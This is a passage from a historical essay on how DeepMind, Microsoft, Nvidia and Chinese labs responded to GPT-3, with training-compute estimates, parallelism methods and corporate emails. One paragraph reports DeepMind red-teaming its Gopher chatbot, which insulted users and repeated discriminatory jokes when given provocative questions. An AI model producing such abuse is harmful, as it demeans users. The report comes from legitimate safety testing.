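Some of this explanation must date from later. Hassabis now says that language models also become grounded through feedback from the people hired to test them, but OpenAI had not trained the GPT-3 of May 2020 on such feedback. He was also talking to Mallaby after ChatGPT had made his old view look like a serious mistake, and by then it was more flattering to have changed his mind in 2020 than in 2022. Still, Gopher is evidence for 2020. DeepMind is unlikely to have used 4,096 chips for more than five weeks against its chief executive's wishes, and Hassabis is one of the paper's authors.

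Branwen was therefore largely right about Hassabis, who until the spring of 2020 had preferred neuroscience, games and reinforcement learning and disdained OpenAI's method. But he was wrong about the lab as a whole, where Irving and others had been working on larger language models since late 2019. Branwen also overestimated how stubborn DeepMind's leaders were. He had predicted that OpenAI's rivals would not admit their mistake until it was too late to catch up, but DeepMind trained a better model than GPT-3 before the end of 2020.

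Two of Branwen's other remarks turned out better. He had said that DeepMind would "pour on the gas" once somebody found a design that scaled, which fairly describes what it did. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also suggested that other AI systems could have a large language model "plugged into" them to supply world knowledge. If so, even a lab that expected to build intelligence from separate modules had a reason to train a large language model.

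Hassabis's change of mind did not make language models DeepMind's first priority. When the lab announced Gopher, it presented the model as one part of a broader research portfolio, and its next large model, Chinchilla, used about the same compute. The urgency came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A few months later, Hassabis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that he was already familiar with such systems but that the public's reaction to ChatGPT had surprised him. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine* (2026) quotes a passage of Mallaby's book that describes DeepMind's difficult shift "from science to engineering, from research to products".

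Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese history of the lab published when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive that August, describes two competing approaches to general intelligence, with OpenAI's language models beating DeepMind's reinforcement learning. This is accurate about products and public attention but oversimplifies 2020, when DeepMind was pursuing both approaches and was briefly ahead of OpenAI in language models. The two approaches have since merged. Mallaby points out that reinforcement learning is central to newer language models that reason through problems, the skill that had improved least with Gopher's size.

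### A year without an announcement

Fortune (2021) reported on the day of the announcement that Gopher was more accurate than other very large models on many tasks, although some of them were bigger. The model was already a year old by then, though a reader could easily have concluded that DeepMind had needed 18 months to respond to GPT-3.

*Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), the post that announced Gopher, gives no reason for the delay but describes the lab's general attitude. DeepMind would "remain cautious and thoughtful", which meant stepping back to map the risks and study how to reduce them. The lab published two other papers the same day, one classifying 21 ethical and social risks of language models and the other describing the model that looks up passages in a database. Preparing the three papers together would have taken longer than writing up Gopher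 alone.

Testing Gopher also took time. The team measured how it responded to abusive text and whether it linked occupations with men or women. They also turned it into a chatbot with a prompt asking it to be respectful, polite and inclusive. Its answers could be impressive, but it also confidently stated that no country in South America speaks French. The team counted this as an error because of French Guiana, which is actually part of France. When DeepMind deliberately attacked the chatbot with provocative questions written by Gopher itself, the chatbot insulted users and repeated discriminatory jokes. These results gave DeepMind a sincere reason to study the model before drawing attention to it.

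These tests explain only part of the delay. The paper compares Gopher with Jurassic-1, announced in August 2021, and with the Microsoft and Nvidia model, announced that October, so the team was still adding results in the autumn. But the team could have published a shorter paper in the spring and the rest later. Computing power was not the obstacle, because the tests together took less than 1 percent as many operations as the training.

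DeepMind may also have kept quiet for competitive reasons. It had generally been more reluctant than Google to share its models, and silence let it use a better model than GPT-3 in its own research without encouraging rivals to match it. DeepMind hasn't confirmed this motive, and it did eventually publish the model's design and training in detail. Caution, slow work and self-interest were all reasons to wait, and the evidence doesn't show which mattered most.

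The delay misled people who were trying to predict AI progress. In September 2021, 73 participants in a forecasting competition predicted the best score that any AI would reach on the 57-subject exam. On average, they expected 57.1 percent by June 2022 and 63.4 percent by June 2023, which implies that an AI would reach Gopher's 60 percent around the end of 2022. DeepMind had finished training Gopher nine months before the participants made these forecasts.

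Branwen made a similar mistake. In October 2020 he noted that no published model came near GPT-3, and DeepMind began training Gopher within about four weeks. In a forum comment in mid-2021, about half a year after Gopher was finished, he acknowledged "some imitation and catchup" but wrote that nobody had built a model much bigger than GPT-3, let alone one more than 100 times bigger. He thought this was because nobody who mattered at the large companies really believed in scaling or was willing to commit the resources for it.

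The observation was correct even with Gopher included, since Gopher used 1.6 times GPT-3's compute, which is not much more. The part about resources also holds up fairly well, because DeepMind could have afforded to train a far larger model and didn't. But Branwen had raised his standard since 2020, when he thought DeepMind would not build anything like GPT-3. By 2021 he was asking why nobody had gone a hundred times further, and a company could take scaling seriously without doing that.

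How much Branwen should have concluded from DeepMind's silence depends on how long labs usually waited to announce their models. Google had announced T5 and Meena about a month after training them, GShard after two months and Switch after three. Anyone who assumed DeepMind would announce as quickly would have expected to hear of a large model by the spring of 2021. But these delays cover only the models Google chose to announce, and leave out any it was still holding back.

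Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that in mid-2021 an outsider thought there was a 50 percent chance that DeepMind had trained a model on GPT-3's scale by the end of 2020. If there was only a 10 percent chance that the lab would keep such a model quiet for half a year, hearing nothing should have lowered the outsider's estimate to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9 percent

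If the lab had a 60 percent chance of keeping the model quiet, the same calculation gives 38 percent. Silence is nearly conclusive under the first assumption but barely changes an outsider's estimate under the second. DeepMind waited a year to announce Gopher, so the second assumption was closer to the truth, but nobody outside the lab could have known that at the time.

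## Microsoft and Nvidia's Turing models

Nvidia and Microsoft had a commercial reason to publicize large language models. Nvidia makes chips for training AI and Microsoft rents such chips through its Azure cloud service, so anyone who wants to train a model is a potential customer. DeepMind, by contrast, could use Gopher without telling anyone about it. Nvidia and Microsoft had each set a size record for dense models before OpenAI published GPT-3. Microsoft also helped build the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, and in October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced a joint model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

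### Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, trained three models with GPT-2's design at Nvidia, on the same text and for the same number of steps. They measured the models' perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower means better prediction) and how often the models supplied the missing last word in LAMBADA.

| Parameters | Chips | Perplexity on Wikipedia | LAMBADA |
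|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 64 | 19.3 | 45.2% |
| 2.5 billion | 128 | 12.8 | 61.7% |
| 8.3 billion | 512 | 10.8 | 66.5% |
| Previous record | – | 15.8 | 63.2% |

Each model processed about 157 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training the largest took 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fortieth of GPT-3's compute. That amount of training took about nine days on 512 of Nvidia's V100 chips.

The team also removed an apparent limit on scaling. Other researchers had found that models like Google's BERT got worse beyond about 340 million parameters. Shoeybi and colleagues changed the order of some operations inside each layer, and results then kept improving as the models grew to 3.9 billion parameters. A lab that had seen only the earlier result could reasonably have concluded that larger models of this kind were a waste of money, when the problem was a design flaw. The Nvidia team called further scaling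 "a promising line of investigation" and published its code, which several other labs later used.

Microsoft's Turing-NLG followed on February 10, 2020. It had 17 billion parameters, and its developers copied Nvidia's training schedule to compare the two models fairly. So it also processed 157 billion tokens, using about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is 5 percent of GPT-3's compute, less than half of T5's and about a seventh of Meena's, although both of those Google models had fewer parameters.

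Turing-NLG came from an applied research group at Microsoft that was already putting its work into Bing, Office and Xbox. Microsoft gave a commercial reason for wanting a large model, applying the modest claim about larger models to the cost of training examples. People have to write these examples by hand, so a model that needs fewer of them saves money. After a few thousand examples, Turing-NLG answered questions better than an older system that had gone through the full set, of at most 100,000 examples, several times. One of the forum readers of August 2020 thought Microsoft had trained Turing-NLG largely to test its training software, DeepSpeed. That may be partly right, since Microsoft released the software on the same day as the model.

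### Splitting a model across chips

Neither model fits on a single chip during training. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, count 20 bytes of memory per parameter: 6 for the parameter itself (stored at two levels of precision), 6 for its latest adjustment, and 8 for running averages that guide later adjustments. At that rate Megatron-LM needs 166 gigabytes, while a V100 chip has at most 32. Engineers have three main ways to divide the work among chips.

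In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes different pieces of text. The chips then combine their adjustments so the copies stay identical. This speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each chip needs. The speedup is also limited, because the model learns less well if the chips process too much text between adjustments.

Tensor parallelism, Nvidia's main contribution in Megatron-LM, splits each layer. The feed-forward part of a layer multiplies a token's numbers, X, by a table of parameters A, applies a fixed function f to each result, and multiplies by a second table B. Nvidia cut A into two sets of columns and B into two matching sets of rows:

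f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

One chip calculates the first term and another the second, and they add their results at the end. If Nvidia had cut A into rows instead, the chips would have had to exchange results before applying f, because f of a sum is not the sum of the separate f's. Even with Nvidia's cut, the chips must combine results twice per layer on the forward pass and twice on the backward pass. The method works well only over very fast connections, such as those inside one server.

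Pipeline parallelism, the method DeepMind used to divide Gopher's layers among groups of chips, involves much less communication, so the groups can sit in different servers. However, the later groups have nothing to do until the first pieces of text reach them, and the earlier ones finish first. With P groups and M pieces of text, the share of time the chips spend working is

M / (M + P − 1)

DeepSpeed's main addition in 2020 was ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), a method that removes duplicate storage from data parallelism. Each copy of the model keeps only a share of the records that every copy would otherwise keep in full, and gets the rest from the other copies when it needs them. This let Microsoft split Turing-NLG across 4 chips instead of 16. Microsoft needed only 256 V100s for a batch size that would have required 1,024 with Nvidia's software alone, and training took a third of the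 time.

For their joint model, Microsoft and Nvidia combined all three methods. They split each layer across the 8 chips in a server and divided the 105 layers among 35 servers, so one copy of the model filled 280 chips. They ran several copies at once. With eight copies, each handles 240 of the 1,920 sequences in a batch. If the sequences go through one at a time, the formula gives 240 / (240 + 35 − 1), or 88 percent. With twelve copies, each handles 160 sequences, and the figure falls to 82 percent. A lab with more chips therefore gets less out of each one, but the loss is small enough for a company with the money to ignore.

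### Kevin Scott's email

This engineering did not come easily to Microsoft. On June 12, 2019, Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, sent an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates (Scott, 2019). He admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed to build game-playing programs. He took them more seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. After looking into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models, he "got very, very worried".

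Scott's main example was the 340-million-parameter version of BERT. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still took about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure was not good enough. By then, Google had had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Scott could already see the results in Google Search, which had gained ten percentage points on a question-answering measure Microsoft tracked, and in Gmail, where sentence completion was getting "scarily good". Microsoft's deep learning teams were very small, and the company was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

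Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, the same day, writing that it explained "why I want us to do this". Confino (2024) credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI, but Nadella's wording suggests that he had already made up his mind. According to OODA Loop (2024), the email became public in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. Redactions cover most of its four pages, including whatever Scott wrote about OpenAI's own prospects.

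Scott was worried about scale 13 months before Jones and Branwen wrote about it. However, he meant scale in a broader sense than they did, including data centers, chips, networks and software as well as the size of models. He feared that Google would have better products and that Microsoft lacked the equipment to respond. He did not predict that larger language models would lead to general intelligence.

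The email is also evidence about Google. Scott wrote that the "scale of their ambition" was driving everything at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, from data center design to programming tools. Scott, a senior executive at a competitor, grouped the three labs together, whereas Branwen later contrasted OpenAI with the two Google labs. Like Branwen, Scott was judging Google's labs from outside, and he had a motive to alarm his boss. But he had access to Microsoft's measurements of Google's products and had seen his own engineers struggle to copy Google's work.

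### Paying OpenAI to scale

More of Microsoft's internal correspondence became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a profit-seeking business. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his claims, but the emails about computing were written at the time of the events they describe and have little to do with the dispute.

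Emails between Microsoft executives show that the company was at first unconvinced about backing OpenAI. In 2017 OpenAI wanted a huge amount of computing power for a project on the video game *Dota 2*. According to the technology news site GeekWire, an Azure executive told Nadella that the cost made it "a non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead. In January 2018, in emails quoted by PC Gamer, Nadella wrote that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams or customers. Scott replied that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and could not see what Microsoft would gain from a larger deal.

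By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind about the deal. He and Hood sent Microsoft's board a memo, described in GeekWire's trial coverage, asking it to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. They warned that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. They said building a program without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky" because Microsoft lacked experience and talent. According to the memo, Scott also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, a motive not mentioned in the visible parts of the email. Microsoft would learn what infrastructure to build from such a customer's demands. Google already had customers like this in its own research labs.

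There was still opposition. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (AM 870 The Answer, 2026) recounts that Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI, and that Scott testified that most people at the company were very skeptical of the claims about OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's pitch was that its systems would grow far more powerful with more data and computing. Nadella said in a deposition that he and Scott chose OpenAI because they found its work on transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives. He said this after ChatGPT had proved him right, but his account fits Scott's email, in which Scott wrote that language models, rather than game-playing, had changed his mind.

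Microsoft announced the investment in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would train its models on Azure and that the two companies would develop supercomputing technology together. Within six months they had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Patterson and colleagues put that training run at 10,000 V100 chips. Microsoft's own researchers used 256 chips of the same type for Turing-NLG, a record-breaking model, so Microsoft was providing OpenAI with about 39 times as many. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified at the trial that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and that it was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development".

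OpenAI's researchers had the idea and took the technical risk, but they had a rich backer. Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, had agreed to fund them ten months before the GPT-3 paper. Readers in 2020 who worried about alerting OpenAI's richer competitors could have learned from the news that Microsoft was already involved. Hiring another lab is one way for a company to take scaling seriously, and for Microsoft it was probably faster than doing the work alone.

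Investing $1 billion in OpenAI also limited Microsoft's commitment. By Jones's estimate, Microsoft was spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, so the investment was roughly 5 percent of one year's budget. If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft would still have gained experience in building supercomputers. The investment shows that Nadella and Scott thought large language models were worth a serious bet, but it does not show that they had accepted the scaling hypothesis.

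GPT-3 then strengthened Microsoft's commitment. The company took an exclusive license to the model in September 2020. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, but it did not disclose this until January 2023.

### Megatron-Turing NLG

Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, or MT-NLG, in October 2021. It is a dense model with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion tokens:

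6 × 530 billion × 270 billion ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP

That is 2.7 times GPT-3's compute and 1.7 times Gopher's. The companies trained the model on Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer with 4,480 A100s, the chip that succeeded the V100. At the speeds Smith and colleagues measured, the run would have taken about 48 days on half of those chips or 35 days on three-quarters of them.

The results were good but not in proportion to the expense. The table compares MT-NLG with GPT-3, both given examples in the prompt, and with the best models that other researchers had fine-tuned for each test.

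| Test | GPT-3 | MT-NLG | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4 | 87.2 | – |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) | 77.5 | 84.8 | 91.4 |
| What happens next (HellaSwag) | 79.3 | 82.4 | 93.9 |
| Everyday physical tasks (PiQA) | 82.3 | 83.2 | 90.1 |
| Resolving pronouns (Winogrande) | 77.7 | 78.9 | 91.3 |
| Whether one statement follows from another (ANLI) | 34.0 | 39.6 | 51.4 |

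MT-NLG beat GPT-3 on every test, but mostly by a few points, and it scored well below the specialized models. Its results were more encouraging on HANS, a test built to catch models that rely on superficial cues in a sentence. MT-NLG scored 52 percent without examples, about the same as guessing, but 73 percent with them. Examples did not improve GPT-2's score.

MT-NLG's gains were modest partly because it was trained on too little text for its size, about half a token per parameter. By DeepMind's 2022 rule, the best use of the same compute would have been a model of about 85 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia could not have known this in early 2021. But even if they had scaled up from GPT-3 by following OpenAI's older advice, they would have used about twice its parameters and nearly 400 billion tokens. Instead, they tripled the parameters and used fewer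 tokens than GPT-3 was trained on. That choice is easier to understand if they wanted a record size as well as a capable model.

How much GPT-3 influenced the project is debatable. Microsoft had held the size record before GPT-3 and had helped provide GPT-3's computing, so building another very large model was not a big change in its priorities. Nvidia had also recommended further scaling in 2019. But MT-NLG came more than a year after GPT-3, and the two companies would probably not have invested so much if GPT-3 had been a disappointment.

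The dates and the compute both suggest that GPT-3 substantially influenced MT-NLG. MT-NLG's training text includes web pages from January 2021, so the final run began at least eight months after the GPT-3 paper. Training compute had doubled from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG, then rose more than fiftyfold in the 20 months between Turing-NLG and MT-NLG. Faster chips account for a factor of about four, and the rest came from using many more of them, probably for longer. Smith and colleagues write that earlier gains from increasing model size had "compelled" them to continue the trend, and GPT-3 is their leading example. Microsoft and Nvidia had been scaling language models before GPT-3, but in much smaller steps.

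### Selling chips and cloud services

Both companies could profit from larger models without believing that scale would lead to general intelligence. Labs need more chips to train larger models, whether or not the models turn out to be useful, and Nvidia sells those chips. When Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, Nvidia's post *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World’s Largest Transformer Language Model* pointed out that Microsoft had used Nvidia's DGX-2 systems. Free software that runs well on Nvidia's chips also helps sell them.

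Microsoft's motives were more mixed. In July 2019 Hood noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its capped return on the investment. The company also wanted better products and feared Google. Microsoft had already licensed GPT-3 when MT-NLG's training began, so it did not need its own model just to add similar abilities to Office. MT-NLG made more sense as a test of Microsoft's training software and a way to keep some expertise in-house while the company depended on OpenAI.

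These motives make the models weaker evidence of what Microsoft and Nvidia believed about intelligence. They also make the worry about outside essays less plausible, because a company that sells computing power can encourage others to scale without first being persuaded of the scaling hypothesis. Since September 2019, Nvidia had been telling potential customers that larger language models worked better and giving them the code to build one.

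## Chinese models, PanGu-alpha and Wu Dao

In 2020 Branwen called the Chinese companies "a question mark". Within about a year of the GPT-3 paper, Huawei had announced PanGu-alpha, a dense Chinese language model with more parameters than GPT-3, and a state-backed institute in Beijing had announced Wu Dao, a sparse model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. These parameter counts made the Chinese labs look closer to OpenAI than they were. Huawei trained PanGu-alpha with about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, and the Beijing institute never published a clear description of its largest model.

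In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) studied 26 large Chinese models released from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs. The earliest model they cover is CPM, which has 2.6 billion parameters and came out on December 1, 2020. Its developers trained it for two weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, using about 0.6 percent of the chip time OpenAI used for GPT-3. Half a year after GPT-3, the Chinese labs were publishing smaller models than Google and Nvidia had published in 2019.

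### Baidu's scaling study of 2017

Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, had studied scaling long before that. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu tested neural networks for translation, language modeling, image processing and speech recognition, and found that the error followed a power law in all four. They concluded that these regularities could guide the design of computing systems and showed "the importance of continued computational scaling". OpenAI published its scaling laws more than two years later.

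Baidu did not act on this finding in its own language models. Its first two ERNIE models, from 2019, had 12 or 24 layers, the same as the two standard versions of Google's BERT. Baidu first went well beyond that size with the 10-billion-parameter *ERNIE 3.0*, which came out in July 2021, three and a half years after the scaling study. Baidu trained it on 375 billion tokens with 384 V100 chips, which took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule, or 7 percent of GPT-3's compute.

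Sharan Narang and Mostofa Patwary, who both worked on the study, later left Baidu. Narang went to Google, where he worked on T5 and PaLM, and Patwary went to Nvidia, where he worked on Megatron-LM. The 2017 paper is good evidence that people at Baidu understood early that scale brings predictable gains, but not that the company was committed to scaling. Baidu kept its language models small until after GPT-3, even though it had these results.

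### PanGu-α

Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment and AI chips, built PanGu-α with Peking University, the startup Recurrent AI and the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory. In *PanGu-α*, published on April 26, 2021, Zeng, Ren and colleagues name GPT-3 as an inspiration for the design. They objected that outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's restricted API and that it had learned mainly from English, and they wanted to give researchers a Chinese model of the same kind. Their training text includes web pages from December 2020, so the final run probably began about seven months or more after the GPT-3 paper.

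Finding enough Chinese text was a problem. The largest existing Chinese collections held about 300 gigabytes, while GPT-3's training text came to 570 gigabytes. The team gathered 80 terabytes of raw text and reduced it to 1.1 terabytes. They removed advertisements, near-duplicates, pages with too few Chinese characters, and web documents containing more than three of 724 listed "sensitive" words. After each round of cleaning, they trained a small model on a sample to check whether the text had improved. The final text came to about 260 billion tokens.

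Huawei trained PanGu-alpha on 2,048 of its own Ascend 910 chips, using its own software. The parameters alone filled about 750 gigabytes and each chip had only 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory, so the team divided the model's 64 layers into 16 groups and split each layer across 8 chips. One copy of the model took 128 chips, and the cluster held 16 copies. Microsoft and Nvidia combined the same basic methods for their joint model. Partway through the run, the team moved half the chips to other experiments.

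According to Ding and Xiao, Huawei stopped training the largest version after 40 billion tokens. The 6ND rule then gives

6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²² FLOP

That is about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, less than half of Meena's, and only a little more than Google used for the 11-billion-parameter T5.

The token count is somewhat uncertain. Zeng and colleagues also list the number of training steps and the amount of text in each step, and multiplying these gives 409 billion tokens. If that figure is right, PanGu-α used more compute than GPT-3. But 409 billion is almost exactly ten times the lower figure, so a misplaced digit in the number of steps would explain the difference.

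The model's own results also support the lower figure. On the same held-out web text, the 207-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 15.6, while a 13-billion-parameter version had 17.7, a difference of 4 percent in loss. By OpenAI's scaling law, a model nearly 16 times larger should have reduced the loss by about 19 percent if both models had enough text and training. The larger version should also have had an advantage because its training text contained a much higher share of web pages. The most likely explanation for the small gain is a very short training run.

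DeepMind's work from 2022 suggests how much the short run cost. Besides their rule for dividing compute, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a dense model's loss from its parameters, N, and its tokens, D:

L ≈ 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

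| Model | Too few parameters | Too little text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| PanGu-α, 207 billion parameters | 0.06 | 0.44 | 2.19 |
| Small GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.19 |

By this estimate, PanGu-α would predict text about as well as a version of GPT-3 with one-seventy-fifth as many parameters. The comparison is rough, because DeepMind fitted the formula to English text and to models with a better balance of parameters and tokens. But PanGu-α gained almost nothing from its extra parameters, and its shortage of training text was a serious handicap.

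The published tests are not enough to judge how good the 207-billion-parameter version of PanGu-alpha was. Zeng and colleagues ran their standard tests only on the 2.6-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions, and the larger of these scored about 3 points higher on average. For the 207-billion-parameter version, they reported perplexity and writing samples. They judged roughly 90 percent of its poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable, but acknowledged that its longer answers contained irrelevant or illogical sentences. When they asked how to train a cat, it recommended finding the cat a good owner and brushing its teeth. They also noted that the loss was still falling when training ended, and called their models under-trained.

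Huawei probably meant to train on more text, since the team had prepared more than six times as much as the model used. For a run of only 5 × 10²² FLOP, the model would have had about 45 billion parameters even under OpenAI's older advice, and about 20 billion under DeepMind's later rule. A 207-billion-parameter model made more sense as a demonstration that Huawei's chips and software could train one that large. Huawei advertised this and stressed that both the hardware and the software were Chinese. In that respect, its motives resembled Nvidia's.

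Ding and Xiao give PanGu-α as an example of a Chinese model held back by a lack of compute. Their other example is PLUG, a 27-billion-parameter model that the online retailer Alibaba announced a week earlier. Alibaba had planned to train it for 120 days on 128 of Nvidia's A100 chips, but cut this to 35 days.

### Wu Dao

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced Wu Dao 1.0 in March 2021. Synced (2021) reported in *China’s GPT-3?* that Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University and BAAI's academic vice president, had led more than 100 scientists from several institutions. Wu Dao was a collection of four models:

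| Model | Main use | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan | Chinese and English text | 2.6 billion |
| Wen Lan | Images together with text | 1 billion |
| Wen Hui | Text, with an emphasis on reasoning | 11.3 billion |
| Wen Su | Proteins and genes | not given |

The largest model was about the size of T5. Wen Yuan was the December 2020 model CPM under another name. BAAI claimed that it performed comparably to GPT-3 on 20 Chinese language tasks. This was a low standard, because about 93 percent of the words in GPT-3's training text were English, and the rest covered all other languages, including Chinese.

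Wu Dao 2.0 followed on June 1, at BAAI's annual conference. Du (2021) reported in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* that it had 1.75 trillion parameters, 150 billion more than Google's Switch Transformer. Like Switch, it was a sparse model. BAAI wrote its own software for sparse models, FastMoE, which could run on ordinary GPUs and Chinese supercomputers, while Google's depended on its TPUs. In the demonstrations, Wu Dao wrote poems and essays in Chinese, answered questions, captioned pictures and generated pictures from descriptions. It also wrote the words for a "virtual student".

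Much of the press reported the announcement uncritically. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described one enormous model "seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more". AI Business' *Chinese AI academics claim to have created the world's largest language model* (2021) reported that Tang called it the largest model in the world. *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021), in the state-run Global Times, presented the record as a sign of China's ambition to lead the world in AI.

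Ding and Xiao conclude that Wu Dao 2.0 was overhyped. Like its predecessor, it was a series of models, and reporters attributed the abilities of different models to a single system. CogView, with 4 billion parameters, produced the pictures. The language model, CPM-2, described in a paper that June, came in a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a sparse one with 198 billion, about a ninth of the advertised number. BAAI also compared Wu Dao's test results with GPT-3's, but the two may have received differently worded prompts, which can change a score considerably.

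No paper clearly describes the model with 1.75 trillion parameters. BAAI may well have trained one, since it had the software and access to supercomputers, and sparse models of that size were no longer unusual. But outsiders can't tell how much text the model was trained on, how many parameters it used for each token, or whether it outperformed the smaller models in the series. Without the first two figures, they can't calculate its training compute.

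A sparse model's parameter count is a poor measure of the effort behind it, as a later model from Alibaba illustrates. M6-10T, announced in October 2021, had 10 trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as Wu Dao 2.0. Alibaba trained it on 512 V100 chips for ten days, about 3 percent of the chip time OpenAI used for GPT-3 on the same type of chip. Wu Dao 2.0 could have taken more or less compute than M6-10T. Its size is evidence that BAAI wanted the record and could build very large sparse networks, but not that BAAI had matched GPT-3.

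Statements by BAAI's leaders at the conference are better evidence of their beliefs. Du reported that its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, told the audience, "The way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer." That is close to the scaling hypothesis, and more direct than what most Western executives had said about it in public by then. Huang Tiejun, the academy's director, was more guarded. He thought the few largest and best models would win commercially, but that big models alone would not achieve general intelligence. BAAI was also planning separate models of physics and of living things, which it hoped to combine with Wu Dao eventually.

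### Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer, came much closer to GPT-3 in October 2021. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Yuan 1.0*, describe a dense model with 245.7 billion parameters that they trained on 180 billion tokens, using 2,128 graphics chips:

6 × 245.7 billion × 180 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about 85 percent of GPT-3's compute and five times as much as PanGu-α's. The Inspur team reported a higher figure for Yuan, an eighth more than GPT-3's. They multiplied by 8 instead of 6 because, like DeepMind with Gopher, they counted the operations that their chips repeated to save memory. Ding and Xiao repeat Inspur's comparison, but Yuan used slightly less compute than GPT-3 when both are counted the same way.

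Wu and colleagues also reported a lower training loss than GPT-3's, 1.64 against 1.73. This doesn't show that Yuan was the better model, because average loss depends on how text is divided into tokens and how predictable it is, and Yuan learned from Chinese while GPT-3 learned mostly from English. It is more useful to compare Yuan with other Chinese models. On a set of general-knowledge questions, without examples, Yuan gave exactly the right answer 31 percent of the time, against 23 percent for ERNIE 3.0 and 5 percent for PanGu-α. The PanGu-α figure matches the result Huawei published for its 13-billion-parameter version.

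In the team's test, people trying to tell Yuan's writing from that of human authors were right 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The test used only 24 pieces by the model and 83 completed questionnaires, and many of the pieces were poems or couplets of a line or two. Two years later, in *YUAN 2.0* (2023), Inspur's researchers acknowledged that the first Yuan had resembled GPT-3 in design and had struggled with coding, calculation and logical reasoning, which they blamed on a lack of such material in its training text.

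Baidu's next model, described in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021), came out in December 2021 and enlarged ERNIE 3.0 from 10 billion parameters to 260 billion. Like its predecessor and unlike GPT-3, Titan learned from a database of facts as well as from ordinary text. Baidu also trained it to tell real passages from machine-written ones, so that it could discard its own less believable answers. The team chose a dense design because, as far as they knew, sparse models had not yet outperformed dense ones. They reported the best results to date on 68 sets of test questions.

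It is unclear how much compute Titan used. Ding and Xiao estimate that it used about as much as GPT-3, based on a passage about 2,048 V100 chips running for 28 days. But in that passage Sun and colleagues were estimating the compute needed to train GPT-3 itself. They don't report how many tokens Titan processed, and they were still training it when they published the paper. Titan would have needed about 200 billion tokens to equal GPT-3's compute. Baidu had enough text and chips for this, so Titan may have reached that level.

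| Dense model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 billion | 40 billion | 5.0 × 10²² |
| ERNIE 3.0 | Baidu | July 2021 | 10 billion | 375 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 2.7 × 10²³ |
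| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 | 260 billion | not reported | unknown |

Yuan is thus the first Chinese model for which the published figures show compute close to GPT-3's. It appeared about 17 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and ten months after DeepMind finished Gopher, which used nearly twice Yuan's compute.

### State-backed labs

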